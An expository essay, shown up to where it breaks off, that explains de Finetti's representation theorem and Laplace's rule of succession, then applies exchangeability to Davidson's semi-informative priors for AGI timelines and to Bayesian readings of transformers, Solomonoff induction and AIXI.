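# De Finetti's representation theorem and exchangeability in reasoning about AI

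## From Laplace's rule to de Finetti's theorem, 1774 to 1980

De Finetti's representation theorem, a result in probability theory, concerns someone who faces an endless series of observations, such as coin tosses, and thinks the order of the results carries no information. This indifference to order is called exchangeability. Such a person must predict exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias, the tosses were independent given that bias, and she had started with a probability distribution over the bias's possible values. She does not have to assume the bias at the outset, because this way of predicting follows from exchangeability.

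The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) presented an early version of the theorem at a congress in Bologna in 1928. *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"* (Alvarez-Melis and Broderick, 2015) gives that paper in English. De Finetti published the theorem in 1930 and connected it to his philosophy of probability in a 1937 essay. Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as data come in, count it among their foundations. Writers on AI have since used the theorem, or mathematics close to it. Tom Davidson's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human, start from an older rule that the theorem explains. Some theorists describe language models as exchangeable predictors, and the "natural latents" of John Wentworth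 and David Lorell are hidden quantities that play a role like the coin's bias.

### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable an event is on the next trial if it has happened s times in n trials. Thomas Bayes had treated the same problem in an essay published posthumously in 1764. According to Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989), Laplace apparently reached his solution independently.

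Call the unknown chance of success t. Laplace assumed that the trials are independent given t, and that before any trial every value of t between 0 and 1 is equally probable. For a given t, a particular string of n trials with s successes has probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Averaging over all values of t gives

∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dt = s!(n − s)! / (n + 1)!

The same string with one more success at the end has probability (s + 1)!(n − s)! / (n + 2)!, by the same integral. Dividing this by the probability of the original string gives the rule of succession: the probability of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Before any trial it is 1/2, and after n successes in n trials it is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

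Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He dated the start of recorded history to five thousand years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again tomorrow. Zabell thinks perhaps no other statement of Laplace's has drawn so much ridicule. But Laplace immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

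The rule gives much weaker support to general laws than to predictions about the next case. If the first n of N trials are all successes, the probability that all N will be successes is (n + 1)/(N + 1). So after five thousand years of daily sunrises, the probability of another five thousand years without a miss is only about one half. The English philosopher C. D. Broad pointed this out in 1918, and contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

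Broad had derived Laplace's rule without assuming an unknown chance. He imagined an urn with a finite number of black and white balls, took every possible proportion of black to be equally probable, and drew balls without replacement. The rule held whatever the size of the urn, as Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had also found in 1799. Zabell explains the agreement by two properties that Broad's set-up shares with Laplace's: strings with the same number of successes are equally probable, and in n trials each number of successes from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). These properties fix the probability of every string, so the unknown chance is unnecessary.

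### Exchangeable beliefs

De Finetti found the unknown chance in Laplace's derivation obscure. He held that a probability is somebody's degree of belief. One can have a degree of belief about tomorrow's sunrise because we can observe whether it happens, but no observation settles what the chance of a sunrise was. And if a chance is a probability, it ought to be somebody's degree of belief too, and it is hard to see whose, or why anyone should be uncertain about it.

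De Finetti started from beliefs about the outcomes themselves. The statistician Philip Dawid writes that most people would simply assume that coin tosses are independent trials with a constant chance, whereas de Finetti asked when and why that model would be reasonable. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers quotes the passage in *Struggling with de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles.

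His answer relies on exchangeability. Beliefs about a sequence are exchangeable if they give every reordering of the same outcomes the same probability. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the probability of a string then depends only on its length and on how many 1s it contains. Laplace's rule has this property. Multiplying its probabilities at each step gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20 for the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 for the string 1, 1, 1, 0.

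Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each one has the same probabilities whatever the others turned out to be. A person whose beliefs are exchangeable but not i.i.d. can learn from earlier observations. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives an example with coins that also works with urns. One urn holds three red balls and one blue, and the other holds one red and three blue. Someone picks an urn by a fair coin toss, keeps the choice secret, and then repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back.

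For an onlooker, the first ball is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the probability that the second is red rises to 5/8, because a red ball is evidence for the mostly red urn. The draws are therefore not independent for the onlooker, but the order of the colours does not affect the probability of a sequence: red-red-blue, red-blue-red and blue-red-red each have probability 3/32. After h reds in n draws, the odds in favour of the mostly red urn are 3²ʰ⁻ⁿ to 1. Eight reds in ten draws give odds of 729 to 1, and the probability that the next ball is red is then just under 3/4 for the onlooker. If she had known from the start which urn it was, the draws would have been i.i.d. for her and she would have had nothing to learn from them.

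Many sequences do not warrant exchangeable beliefs. Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, considers a footballer practising penalties. Three misses followed by two goals is presumably more probable than the same outcomes with the two goals first, since practice improves aim.

### The theorem and why it holds

Take an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and suppose that a person's beliefs about every finite stretch of it are exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every string of n outcomes with s ones,

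P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(t)

Here μ is the mixing distribution and t is the latent parameter, which is unobserved. Given t, the observations are independent. Under the same assumption, the person must be certain that the proportion of 1s will converge to some limit, and μ is her distribution for that limit. De Finetti could accept this meaning of t, since it makes t a long-run frequency rather than a mysterious chance. In Laplace's case, μ is uniform. For the onlooker with two urns, μ puts half its weight on 1/4 and half on 3/4. If μ puts all its weight on a single point, the observations are i.i.d. under her beliefs.

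The proof begins with a run of N observations, where N is far larger than n. Suppose the run contains k ones. Exchangeability makes every arrangement of those k ones and N − k zeros equally probable, so the first n observations are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn with k balls marked 1 and N − k marked 0. The person does not know k, so her probability for the first n results is an average of these urn probabilities, weighted by her probabilities for the values of k. The argument so far is exact and requires only a finite sequence.

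As N grows with n fixed, removing n balls changes the urn's proportions less and less, so drawing without replacement approaches drawing with replacement. With 6 ones among 10 balls, the probability of drawing two 1s in a row is 6/10 × 5/9, about 0.333. With 600 among 1,000 it is about 0.3598, and with replacement it would be 0.36. In the limit, drawing from each urn becomes equivalent to tossing a coin of bias t = k/N, a string with s ones has probability tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the weights on k/N converge to the mixing distribution μ. This distribution is unique because the probability of n ones in a row equals the average of tⁿ under μ, and the averages of t, t², t³ and so on determine a distribution on a bounded interval.

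The same formula covers learning. Suppose the person has seen s ones in n observations and wants the probability that the next m will form a particular string with r ones. By the ordinary definition of conditional probability, this is the probability of the two strings joined together divided by the probability of the first:

∫₀¹ tˢ⁺ʳ(1 − t)ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁻ˢ⁻ʳ dμ(t) / ∫₀¹ tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(t)

One gets the same number by multiplying μ by tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ, rescaling the product so that it totals 1, and applying the theorem's formula to the new string alone. The multiplication and rescaling apply Bayes's theorem to a prior over an unknown chance. Revising one's beliefs about outcomes is therefore the same operation as revising the mixing distribution, and the probability that the next observation is a 1 is the mean of the revised distribution.

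A popular choice of mixing distribution is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to tᵃ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹. After s successes in n trials, its mean is (s + a)/(n + a + b), as if a successes and b failures had come before the first real trial. Laplace's rule of succession is the case a = b = 1, where the distribution is uniform.

Wagenmakers doubts that any of this is new to a Bayesian, who already regards probability as reasonable belief and bases priors on a lack of knowledge, and so has no worry for the theorem to remove. He seems right about the calculations, which are the same either way. But the theorem gives even a convinced Bayesian a way to check the model. Anyone who assumes independent trials with an unknown chance is committed to judging that their order is irrelevant, and it is often easier to say whether one believes that than whether one believes in the chance.

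### Finite sequences

The theorem requires an endless sequence, and its conclusion can fail for a finite one. Koolen (2015), in *Exchangeable vs Mixture of IID for a Pair of Binary Outcomes*, works through the smallest case. If the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities a, b, b and c, the beliefs are exchangeable because 01 and 10 are equally probable. If they were also a mixture of i.i.d. beliefs, each with some probability t of a 1, then c would be the average of t² and b + c the average of t. The variance of t would therefore be c − (b + c)², which simplifies to ac − b² because a + 2b + c = 1. A variance cannot be negative, so a mixture exists only if ac is at least b².

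An urn with one red ball and one blue ball fails the test. Two draws without replacement give red-blue or blue-red with probability 1/2 each, so a = c = 0 and b = 1/2. Kerns and Székely (2006) show the contradiction directly in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*. Two reds never occur, so the mixing distribution would have to put all its weight on a zero chance of red. Two blues never occur either, so it would also have to put all its weight on a chance of red equal to one.

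More generally, mixtures of i.i.d. beliefs never have negative correlations between observations. Draws without replacement are negatively correlated because each red ball taken out makes the next red less probable. The longer an exchangeable sequence is, the closer to zero any negative correlation between its observations must be. A correlation of −0.01 between every pair is possible only in sequences of up to about a hundred observations, and no negative correlation is possible in an endless sequence.

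Kerns and Székely prove that every finite exchangeable sequence has an exact representation if the weights may be negative. For the two-ball urn, the weights are 2 on t = 1/2 and −1/2 on each of t = 0 and t = 1. These weights give the right probabilities, but a weight of −1/2 is hard to interpret as anyone's degree of belief, so the result preserves de Finetti's formula more than his interpretation of it.

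An approximation is more useful in practice. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved that a person's beliefs about the first k observations of an exchangeable sequence of length n are within 2ck/n of the closest mixture of i.i.d. beliefs, where c is the number of values each observation can take. When infinitely many values are possible, the bound is k(k − 1)/n. The distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, is the sum over all possible strings of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. Their main tool was a comparison of draws with and without replacement, which is also the main step in the proof for infinite sequences. They also found examples in which the distance is of this order, so neither bound can be tightened by more than a constant factor.

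For 0-1 data the bound is 4k/n. The first ten outcomes in an exchangeable sequence of a thousand are therefore within 0.04 of a mixture, which is close enough for most purposes. For the first ten of twenty, the bound is 2, the largest possible distance, so it is uninformative. The bound is useful only if the person sees the ten outcomes as the start of a much longer exchangeable sequence, not just as exchangeable with each other.

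Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, measure the gap by relative entropy, a standard way in information theory to quantify how far one distribution is from another. They prove tight bounds that do not depend on the number of possible values.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a mixing distribution exists but does not determine which one. Somebody who is certain that t lies between 1/4 and 3/4 will never give red a probability above 3/4, even after a thousand reds in a row. Serafino's claim that the observed frequency will strongly guide the prediction, whatever the observer's prior, is therefore too strong. The choice of prior also matters a great deal when data are few or all of one kind. Beta distributions with a = b = 1 and a = b = 0.1 both give success a probability of 1/2 on the first trial. After ten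 straight failures, the first gives success a probability of 1/12, or about 8%, and the second gives it about 1%. Both distributions represent exchangeable beliefs, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

The theorem also doesn't imply that anyone's beliefs ought to be exchangeable, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that they ought not to be. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, asks the reader to imagine that the first twenty outcomes of an unknown process are heads and tails in strict alternation, starting with heads. Most people would expect heads next, since the process may well go on alternating. They would not expect heads after an irregular string of ten heads and ten tails. Under exchangeable beliefs, however, heads must have the same probability after both strings, because the strings are reorderings of each other and so are equally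 probable, as are the two longer strings formed by adding heads to each.

After the alternating string of twenty outcomes, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/22, or one half. Suppose someone instead starts with a probability of one in a million for strict alternation and gives the rest to Laplace's assumptions. The string is certain under strict alternation but had a probability of only about 1 in 3.9 million under Laplace's assumptions. The odds after twenty outcomes therefore favor alternation by nearly four to one, and the probability of heads is about 90%. Someone whose beliefs are exchangeable has ruled out such hypotheses from the start, so no amount of data will make them probable.

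The usual defence is to require less symmetry. Under Markov exchangeability, two strings must have the same probability only if they begin with the same symbol and contain the same number of each kind of transition: 0 to 0, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 and 1 to 1. The strings 01100 and 00110 must therefore be equally probable. The string 01010 has as many 1s but different transitions, so its probability may differ. The corresponding theorem, which also requires the sequence to keep returning to its starting symbol, yields a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which each outcome depends on the one before. Such a mixture can account for simple alternation. Schwarz replies that a rational person would also allow for patterns that depend on more than the last outcome, such as two heads and a tail repeated, and that a belief that allows for all of these has no interesting symmetry left.

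Schwarz then suggests how de Finetti could respond. Let D be a finite list of sequences with a clear deterministic pattern. A rational person divides her belief between the sequences in D and all others, and given that the sequence is not in D, her beliefs are a mixture of i.i.d. beliefs. Schwarz worries that these conditional beliefs are not strictly exchangeable, because they exclude some patterned reorderings. The worry looks unnecessary, because exchangeability concerns the probabilities of finite strings. If t is strictly between 0 and 1, any single endless sequence has probability zero, so removing a finite number of them does not change those probabilities. If she also takes Markov chains seriously, she needs to give them a separate share of her belief, since a smooth prior over transition probabilities gives the i.i.d. case probability zero.

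Schwarz offers this as a guess at what de Finetti's followers might say, and ends by asking whether it is what they mean. It does seem to keep the theorem useful, but exchangeability is then no longer a feature of all rational belief. It holds only once one has set aside every pattern worth considering, and whether one has done so must be judged in each case.

In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a LessWrong post, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) use the theorem to argue that people can reason with chances without believing that chances exist. On their reading, a doctor who gives a treatment a 60% chance of success has exchangeable beliefs about patients and has seen or read about enough outcomes for the mixing distribution to concentrate around 0.6. The ordinary reading is that the chance is a property of the treatment. They also read the usual machine learning assumption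 that data are i.i.d. as a statement of exchangeable beliefs, and they mention possible links to language models and natural latents without pursuing them.

The post's title claims more than the theorem supports. The commenter TAG objected that explaining chance in terms of belief does not show that chances don't also exist in the world, and that quantum mechanics may contain some. Herrmann largely agreed, replying that the theorem makes chances unnecessary for standard statistical reasoning but does not rule them out, and that their place in quantum physics is an open question.

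Another commenter, transhumanist_atom_understander, pointed out that exchangeability is always relative to background knowledge, which matters more for applying the theorem. Coin tosses are exchangeable for most people, but they might not be for someone who knows more, such as the coin's position and speed at each toss, or for someone who knows less and doesn't know that the results come from a coin. Schwarz's reader, who sees heads and tails from an unknown source, is in the second position. The footballer's penalties are not exchangeable for a coach who watches the practice, but they would be for someone who gets the same results on shuffled slips of paper.

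## Forecasting AGI by counting failures, 2021 to 2026

If each year of AI research is a trial and success means building AGI, every trial so far has failed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) considered what this record implies for the years ahead. He imagined a forecaster who goes into isolation in 1956 and from then on hears only how much labour and computing power AI research uses each year, and that AGI has not arrived. He asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

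### Laplace's rule and its faults

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/66 for AGI in the next year. The probability of sixteen more years without it is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

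Davidson has two objections to this figure. First, before any research, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. A forecaster who starts out this optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures. Second, the result depends on treating each year as one trial. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial is two years and rises to 99% if it is a month, and there is nothing about AI research that makes one unit a better choice than another.

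Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives the same answer whether one counts in months or years. If an event has not happened during a period T, the probability that it happens in a further period t is t/(T + t). For AGI this gives 16/80, again 20%. But the first objection still applies. After one year of failure, the formula gives a 50% chance of success in the second year, just as it gives a 50% chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. Davidson criticises Pareto distributions, which include this formula as a special case, for treating these two cases alike. The first probability should be much lower, because people had reason to expect a hard problem before they started.

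### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the unknown constant chance but replaces Laplace's uniform distribution with other beta distributions. The forecaster chooses a start-time, a definition of a trial, a first-trial probability and a number of virtual successes. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

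This is the mean of a beta distribution with a = v and b = v(N − 1), updated on n failures. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, v = 1.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how much the forecaster learns from failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and the first fifty trials fail. With v = 0.1, the estimate drops to 1/600. Davidson finds this change far too large, since fifty failures were not very surprising. With v = 10, the estimate falls only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, which give estimates between 1/200 and 1/150.

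The first-trial probability matters more and is harder to choose. Davidson looks at four groups of comparable cases and considers the most informative to be technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. His conservative estimate from this group is 1/300 a year. The best data come from notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The history of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a figure below 1/130. Finally, if scientific fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and fewer than 0.5 of them should arrive in a decade, the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. He calls all these arguments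 fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

With N = 300, v = 1 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. When v = 1, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials simplifies to m/(N − 1 + n + m). For the sixteen years to 2036, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%.

Sixty-four failures have therefore lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Starting at 1/1000 gives about a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, almost entirely because of the starting point. Failures lower high starting probabilities much more. With one virtual success and trials counted in years from 1956, even a first-trial probability close to 1 gives no more than 16/80, or 20%, by 2036. So Laplace's rule and its time-invariant version are at or near the most optimistic end of this family.

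Changing the start-time affects the forecast less than one might expect. In the central case, the forecast rises to 4.8% if the start-time is 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. It falls to 0.22% if the start-time is 5000 BC, but that counts a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights the years by technological progress, the period before 1956 amounts to 139 trials and the forecast is 3.1%.

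### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year counts as one trial however many people work on AI. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He treats 4.3% a year, the average growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as typical, and chooses the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast under either definition. Judging by published papers, AI research has been growing at about 11% a year.

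Each year, a total growing at 11% goes through about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as one growing at 4.3%. So the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. The earlier formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

When Davidson counts trials by computing power, each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. He assumes that computation becomes a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, and considers two levels of spending on the largest training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. His central estimate of 15% is an average of several methods, with half the weight on methods that start counting from a recent date. His estimates for AGI by 2036 are as follows.

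| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Faster growth raises the forecast less than proportionally, because it also adds to the failures already counted. A late start-time excludes most of those failures, which is why the figures in the last column are high.

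To combine the approaches, Davidson gives each of the three kinds of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the approaches under which AGI by 2020 was more probable. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. The central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

The possibility that AGI is impossible needs its own weight, because a beta distribution gives no probability to a chance of exactly zero, and any constant chance above zero makes success certain in an endless series of trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year, an initial weight of 20% on impossibility grows to only 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it grows to 67%, and including it lowers the forecast for 2036 from 18% to 5.9%. The weight grows more in the second case because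 a forecaster who expected early success has more reason to take the failures as evidence that AGI is impossible.

### Are the years exchangeable?

Davidson compares his framework with a prior proposed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which is equivalent to it when v = 1. The framework can also be read through de Finetti's theorem, though Davidson does not do this himself. On this reading, the start-time and the trial definition specify which trials the forecaster regards as exchangeable, while the first-trial probability and the virtual successes determine the mixing distribution. Most of Davidson's evidence from comparable technologies bears on the mixing distribution, and someone could accept all of it while doubting that 1957 and 2027 are exchangeable.

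The record of failures cannot settle that doubt, because reordering 64 failures leaves the record unchanged. Exchangeability only constrains when the first success might come. It requires "success, then failure" to be as probable as "failure, then success", even though AGI needs to be invented only once and any trial after that is imaginary. The first success therefore cannot be more probable on the second trial than on the first, and the same argument covers later trials. This implies that, as seen from 1956, AGI was at least as probable in 1957 as in 1970, whereas Davidson considers 1970 more probable.

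There is a stronger result about the chance of success after a run of failures. Let t be the unknown chance of success, let q = 1 − t, and let mₙ be the average of qⁿ under the mixing distribution. Then mₙ is the probability of n failures in a row, and after n failures the probability of another is mₙ₊₁/mₙ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the averages of the two squares. Applied to q^(n/2) and q^(n/2 + 1), it gives

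(mₙ₊₁)² ≤ mₙ × mₙ₊₂

Dividing both sides by mₙ × mₙ₊₁ gives mₙ₊₁/mₙ ≤ mₙ₊₂/mₙ₊₁. The probability of another failure therefore never falls as failures accumulate, so the chance of success never rises. Both stay constant if the forecaster is already certain of t. Otherwise, each failure shifts probability towards lower values of t.

This result holds for every mixing distribution, including those with a different first-trial probability and those outside the beta family. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030, given failure until then, than it was in 1960 must either deny that years are exchangeable or count something other than years as trials.

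If each 1% increase in total researcher-years counts as a trial and the total grows at a steady 11% a year, every year contains the same number of trials, and the yearly chance of AGI still falls as failures accumulate. The chance can rise only if growth accelerates enough, as it did when spending on computing power surged. If each researcher-year counts as a trial instead, then with one virtual success and 11% growth the yearly chance climbs towards 1 − 1/1.11, or about 10%. Davidson rejects this definition partly because a forecaster would still give AGI about that chance of arriving the next year after a thousand years of growing effort and failure.

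One of Davidson's methods for computing power abandons exchangeability. It assumes that AGI needs between 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks, and 10⁴¹, an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. In its simplest form, each of the twenty factors of ten in this range is equally likely to contain the amount needed. Once developers have tried the first factor without success, the chance for the next is 1/19, then 1/18, and so on. The chance rises because the range has an upper limit, and Davidson acknowledges that beta distributions are badly suited to beliefs of this kind.

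### Davidson's replies and his critics

Davidson agrees that independent trials with a constant chance are unrealistic, and offers two main replies. In the first, he models AGI as requiring several independent achievements, each with its own unknown chance. The yearly chance of completing the set starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He adjusts the inputs to keep the probability of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25%. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, compared with 4.2% in the original model. In simulations where the steps must come one after another, the yearly chance after fifty years is also within about a factor of two of the original.

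The agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing how many steps remain. If the forecaster knows that three independent achievements remain, and applies Laplace's rule to each after 64 years of failure, the 20% forecast drops to 0.8%. Information about progress can change the forecast much more than the choice between Davidson's models, though he deliberately excludes that information.

His second reply, in Appendix 12, drops the trials. The framework implies a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution directly as a statement of belief. This answers the complaint that research does not consist of separate attempts. But the distribution is the same as before, so the chance of success still falls with each failure. Davidson's better argument is that this effect is small. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, even a distribution that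 gives every year the same initial probability yields 5.3% by 2036, compared with 4.2% under the framework. He expects any reasonable alternative to change the forecast by less than a factor of two, unless it singles out the years from 2020 to 2036 as special. Someone who follows AI research might have reason to do that, but someone with only his forecaster's information does not.

Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* lists its academic reviewers as the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Davidson responds to the objection about independent trials at greater length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser. He also credits them with connecting virtual successes to the choice of comparable cases, since a forecaster should be less certain of the chance and use fewer virtual successes if the cases differ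 widely in difficulty. Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout.

Halpern would rather keep rival probability distributions separate, each with its own weight, than merge them into one number. An average of 8% could come from approaches that all give 8%, or from one that gives 40% and four that give zero. The difference does not matter to someone who maximises expected utility, but it could matter to someone who wants above all to avoid a choice they would badly regret.

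The research group Epoch AI published a visual guide to the framework, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader called the prior "useless" and said that a "first trial" is not clear-cut and has no sensible probability with any bearing on later trials.

The point about the first trial is fair, but the calculation doesn't depend on identifying one. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1/300 and has seen no failures has the same beliefs about the future as one who started at 1/200 and has seen a hundred. Those beliefs depend only on the present estimate and how fast failures lower it. However, Davidson gets the present estimate by asking how hard AGI should have looked in 1956, and a reader who finds that question meaningless has no way to choose N.

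A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested that the prior should also work for mind reading and for large extensions of the human lifespan. One could also apply it to a first AI catastrophe. Exchangeable years would then imply that the probability of a catastrophe does not rise after a year without one, even if AI systems become more capable and control more of the economy. Exchangeability seems a worse assumption here than for AGI.

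### The forecast at the end of 2026

Suppose nobody builds AGI in Davidson's sense before the end of 2026. The central calendar-year case then has 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/370, and the probability by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. This is lower than 4.2% mostly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The probability for the sixteen years from the end of 2026 is still about 4.2%. First-trial probabilities of 1/1000 and 1/100 give 0.9% and 5.6% by 2036. Counting researcher-years, with growth still at 11%, gives 5%.

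Davidson made a similar calculation for his combined forecast, which falls from 8.0% to 4.6% if there is no AGI by 2025. The 4.6% figure relies on his 2021 assumptions about computing power. If spending has grown faster than he assumed, more of the trials expected by 2036 have already failed, though more may also be to come.

With one virtual success and calendar years counted from 1956, the probability of AGI by 2036 can now be at most 10/80, or 12.5%, whatever the first-trial probability. A higher forecast requires a different way of counting or evidence from outside the framework. Davidson excludes much of this evidence, including everything AI systems have achieved, trends in their abilities, and the opinions of AI researchers. In 2021 he expected the state of the technology to lower forecasts for the next few years, and he listed scientific research among the tasks on which AI was far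 from human performance. AI systems now do some research themselves, so that reason for lowering the forecast has weakened considerably. A forecaster who knows this also has good reason not to treat 2027 as exchangeable with 1957.

The 2.6% can still serve as a starting point. It corresponds to odds of about 37 to 1 against AGI by 2036, so to reach even odds, a forecaster would need evidence about 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Starting from Davidson's 4.6%, a factor of about 21 would be enough. Recent progress could plausibly supply a factor of that size, but estimating it requires a view of how present abilities lead to AGI, and the count of failed years gives no information about that.

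## Learning agents as Bayesian predictors, from AIXI to the language model tests of 2026

Davidson's forecaster chooses a prior and works out predictions from it. De Finetti's theorem also allows the reverse. Suppose a system only predicts the next observation, and nobody has given it a prior. If its predictions are exchangeable, it still predicts as if it had one:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ P(xₙ₊₁ | θ) dμ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ)

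Here θ is the latent parameter and μ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) is the mixing distribution after Bayesian updating on the observations so far.

For coin tosses, θ is the long-run proportion of heads, so uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about future tosses. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) credits this idea to de Finetti and applies it to transformers, the neural networks behind language models. A transformer can extend a sequence by sampling from its own predictions, so one can find its implicit beliefs about θ by having it continue the sequence many times and recording the proportion of heads in each run.

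Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tested a small transformer that had learned from coin sequences with uniformly distributed biases. They gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads. Across runs, the proportion of heads in the tosses it generated closely followed the beta distribution given by Bayes's theorem, with a = 6 and b = 28. The mean of that distribution, 6/34, is also the probability of heads given by Laplace's rule.

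A single prediction is not enough for this purpose. Suppose coin A is fair, and coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. The next toss has a 1/2 chance of heads for both coins, but in a long continuation A gives about half heads and B gives all or none. One toss would show how B always lands, but it would reveal almost nothing about A. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of coins as an illustration. In the paper's simulations of repeated choices between two options, an algorithm that used long continuations lost up to 60% less reward than one that used single predictions.

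### Solomonoff's mixture and AIXI

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that requires no symmetry at all. It gives a sequence the probability

ξ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ w_ν ν(x₁, …, xₙ)

where ν ranges over all computable environments, meaning all probability distributions over sequences that some program can calculate. The weight w_ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simple environments get more weight.

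De Finetti derives a mixture of i.i.d. distributions from the judgement that order doesn't matter, whereas Solomonoff assumes a mixture from the start and allows its components to have any computable pattern. De Finetti's theorem has content because it requires the components to be i.i.d.; without a restriction, every probability distribution is trivially a mixture with one component, itself. Solomonoff's predictor easily learns Schwarz's alternating heads and tails, since a very short program produces them.

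This predictor's total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true environment, ν*, by at most K(ν*) bits, however long the sequence. To prove this, note that ν* is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ(x₁, …, xₙ) is at least w_ν* times ν*(x₁, …, xₙ). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the bound. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the average excess over a million predictions is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

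The proof fails if the true environment is not in the class. Solomonoff's mixture is not computable, so a world that contains a predictor using it may fall outside the class, and any actual machine can only approximate the mixture.

Around 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards to obtain AIXI, an idealised agent. AIXI uses the same weights over environments that respond to its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing this way. The bound on prediction errors covers only the results of actions that the agent takes. If its prior wrongly puts a lot of weight on an environment in which opening the left door ends all reward, the agent will avoid that door and may never see anything that would correct the mistake.

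### When an agent chooses what it observes

De Finetti's observer watches a sequence that she does not influence. An agent's record consists of actions a and results r, and its probability given θ is

∏ π(aₜ | earlier record) × ∏ P(rₜ | aₜ, θ)

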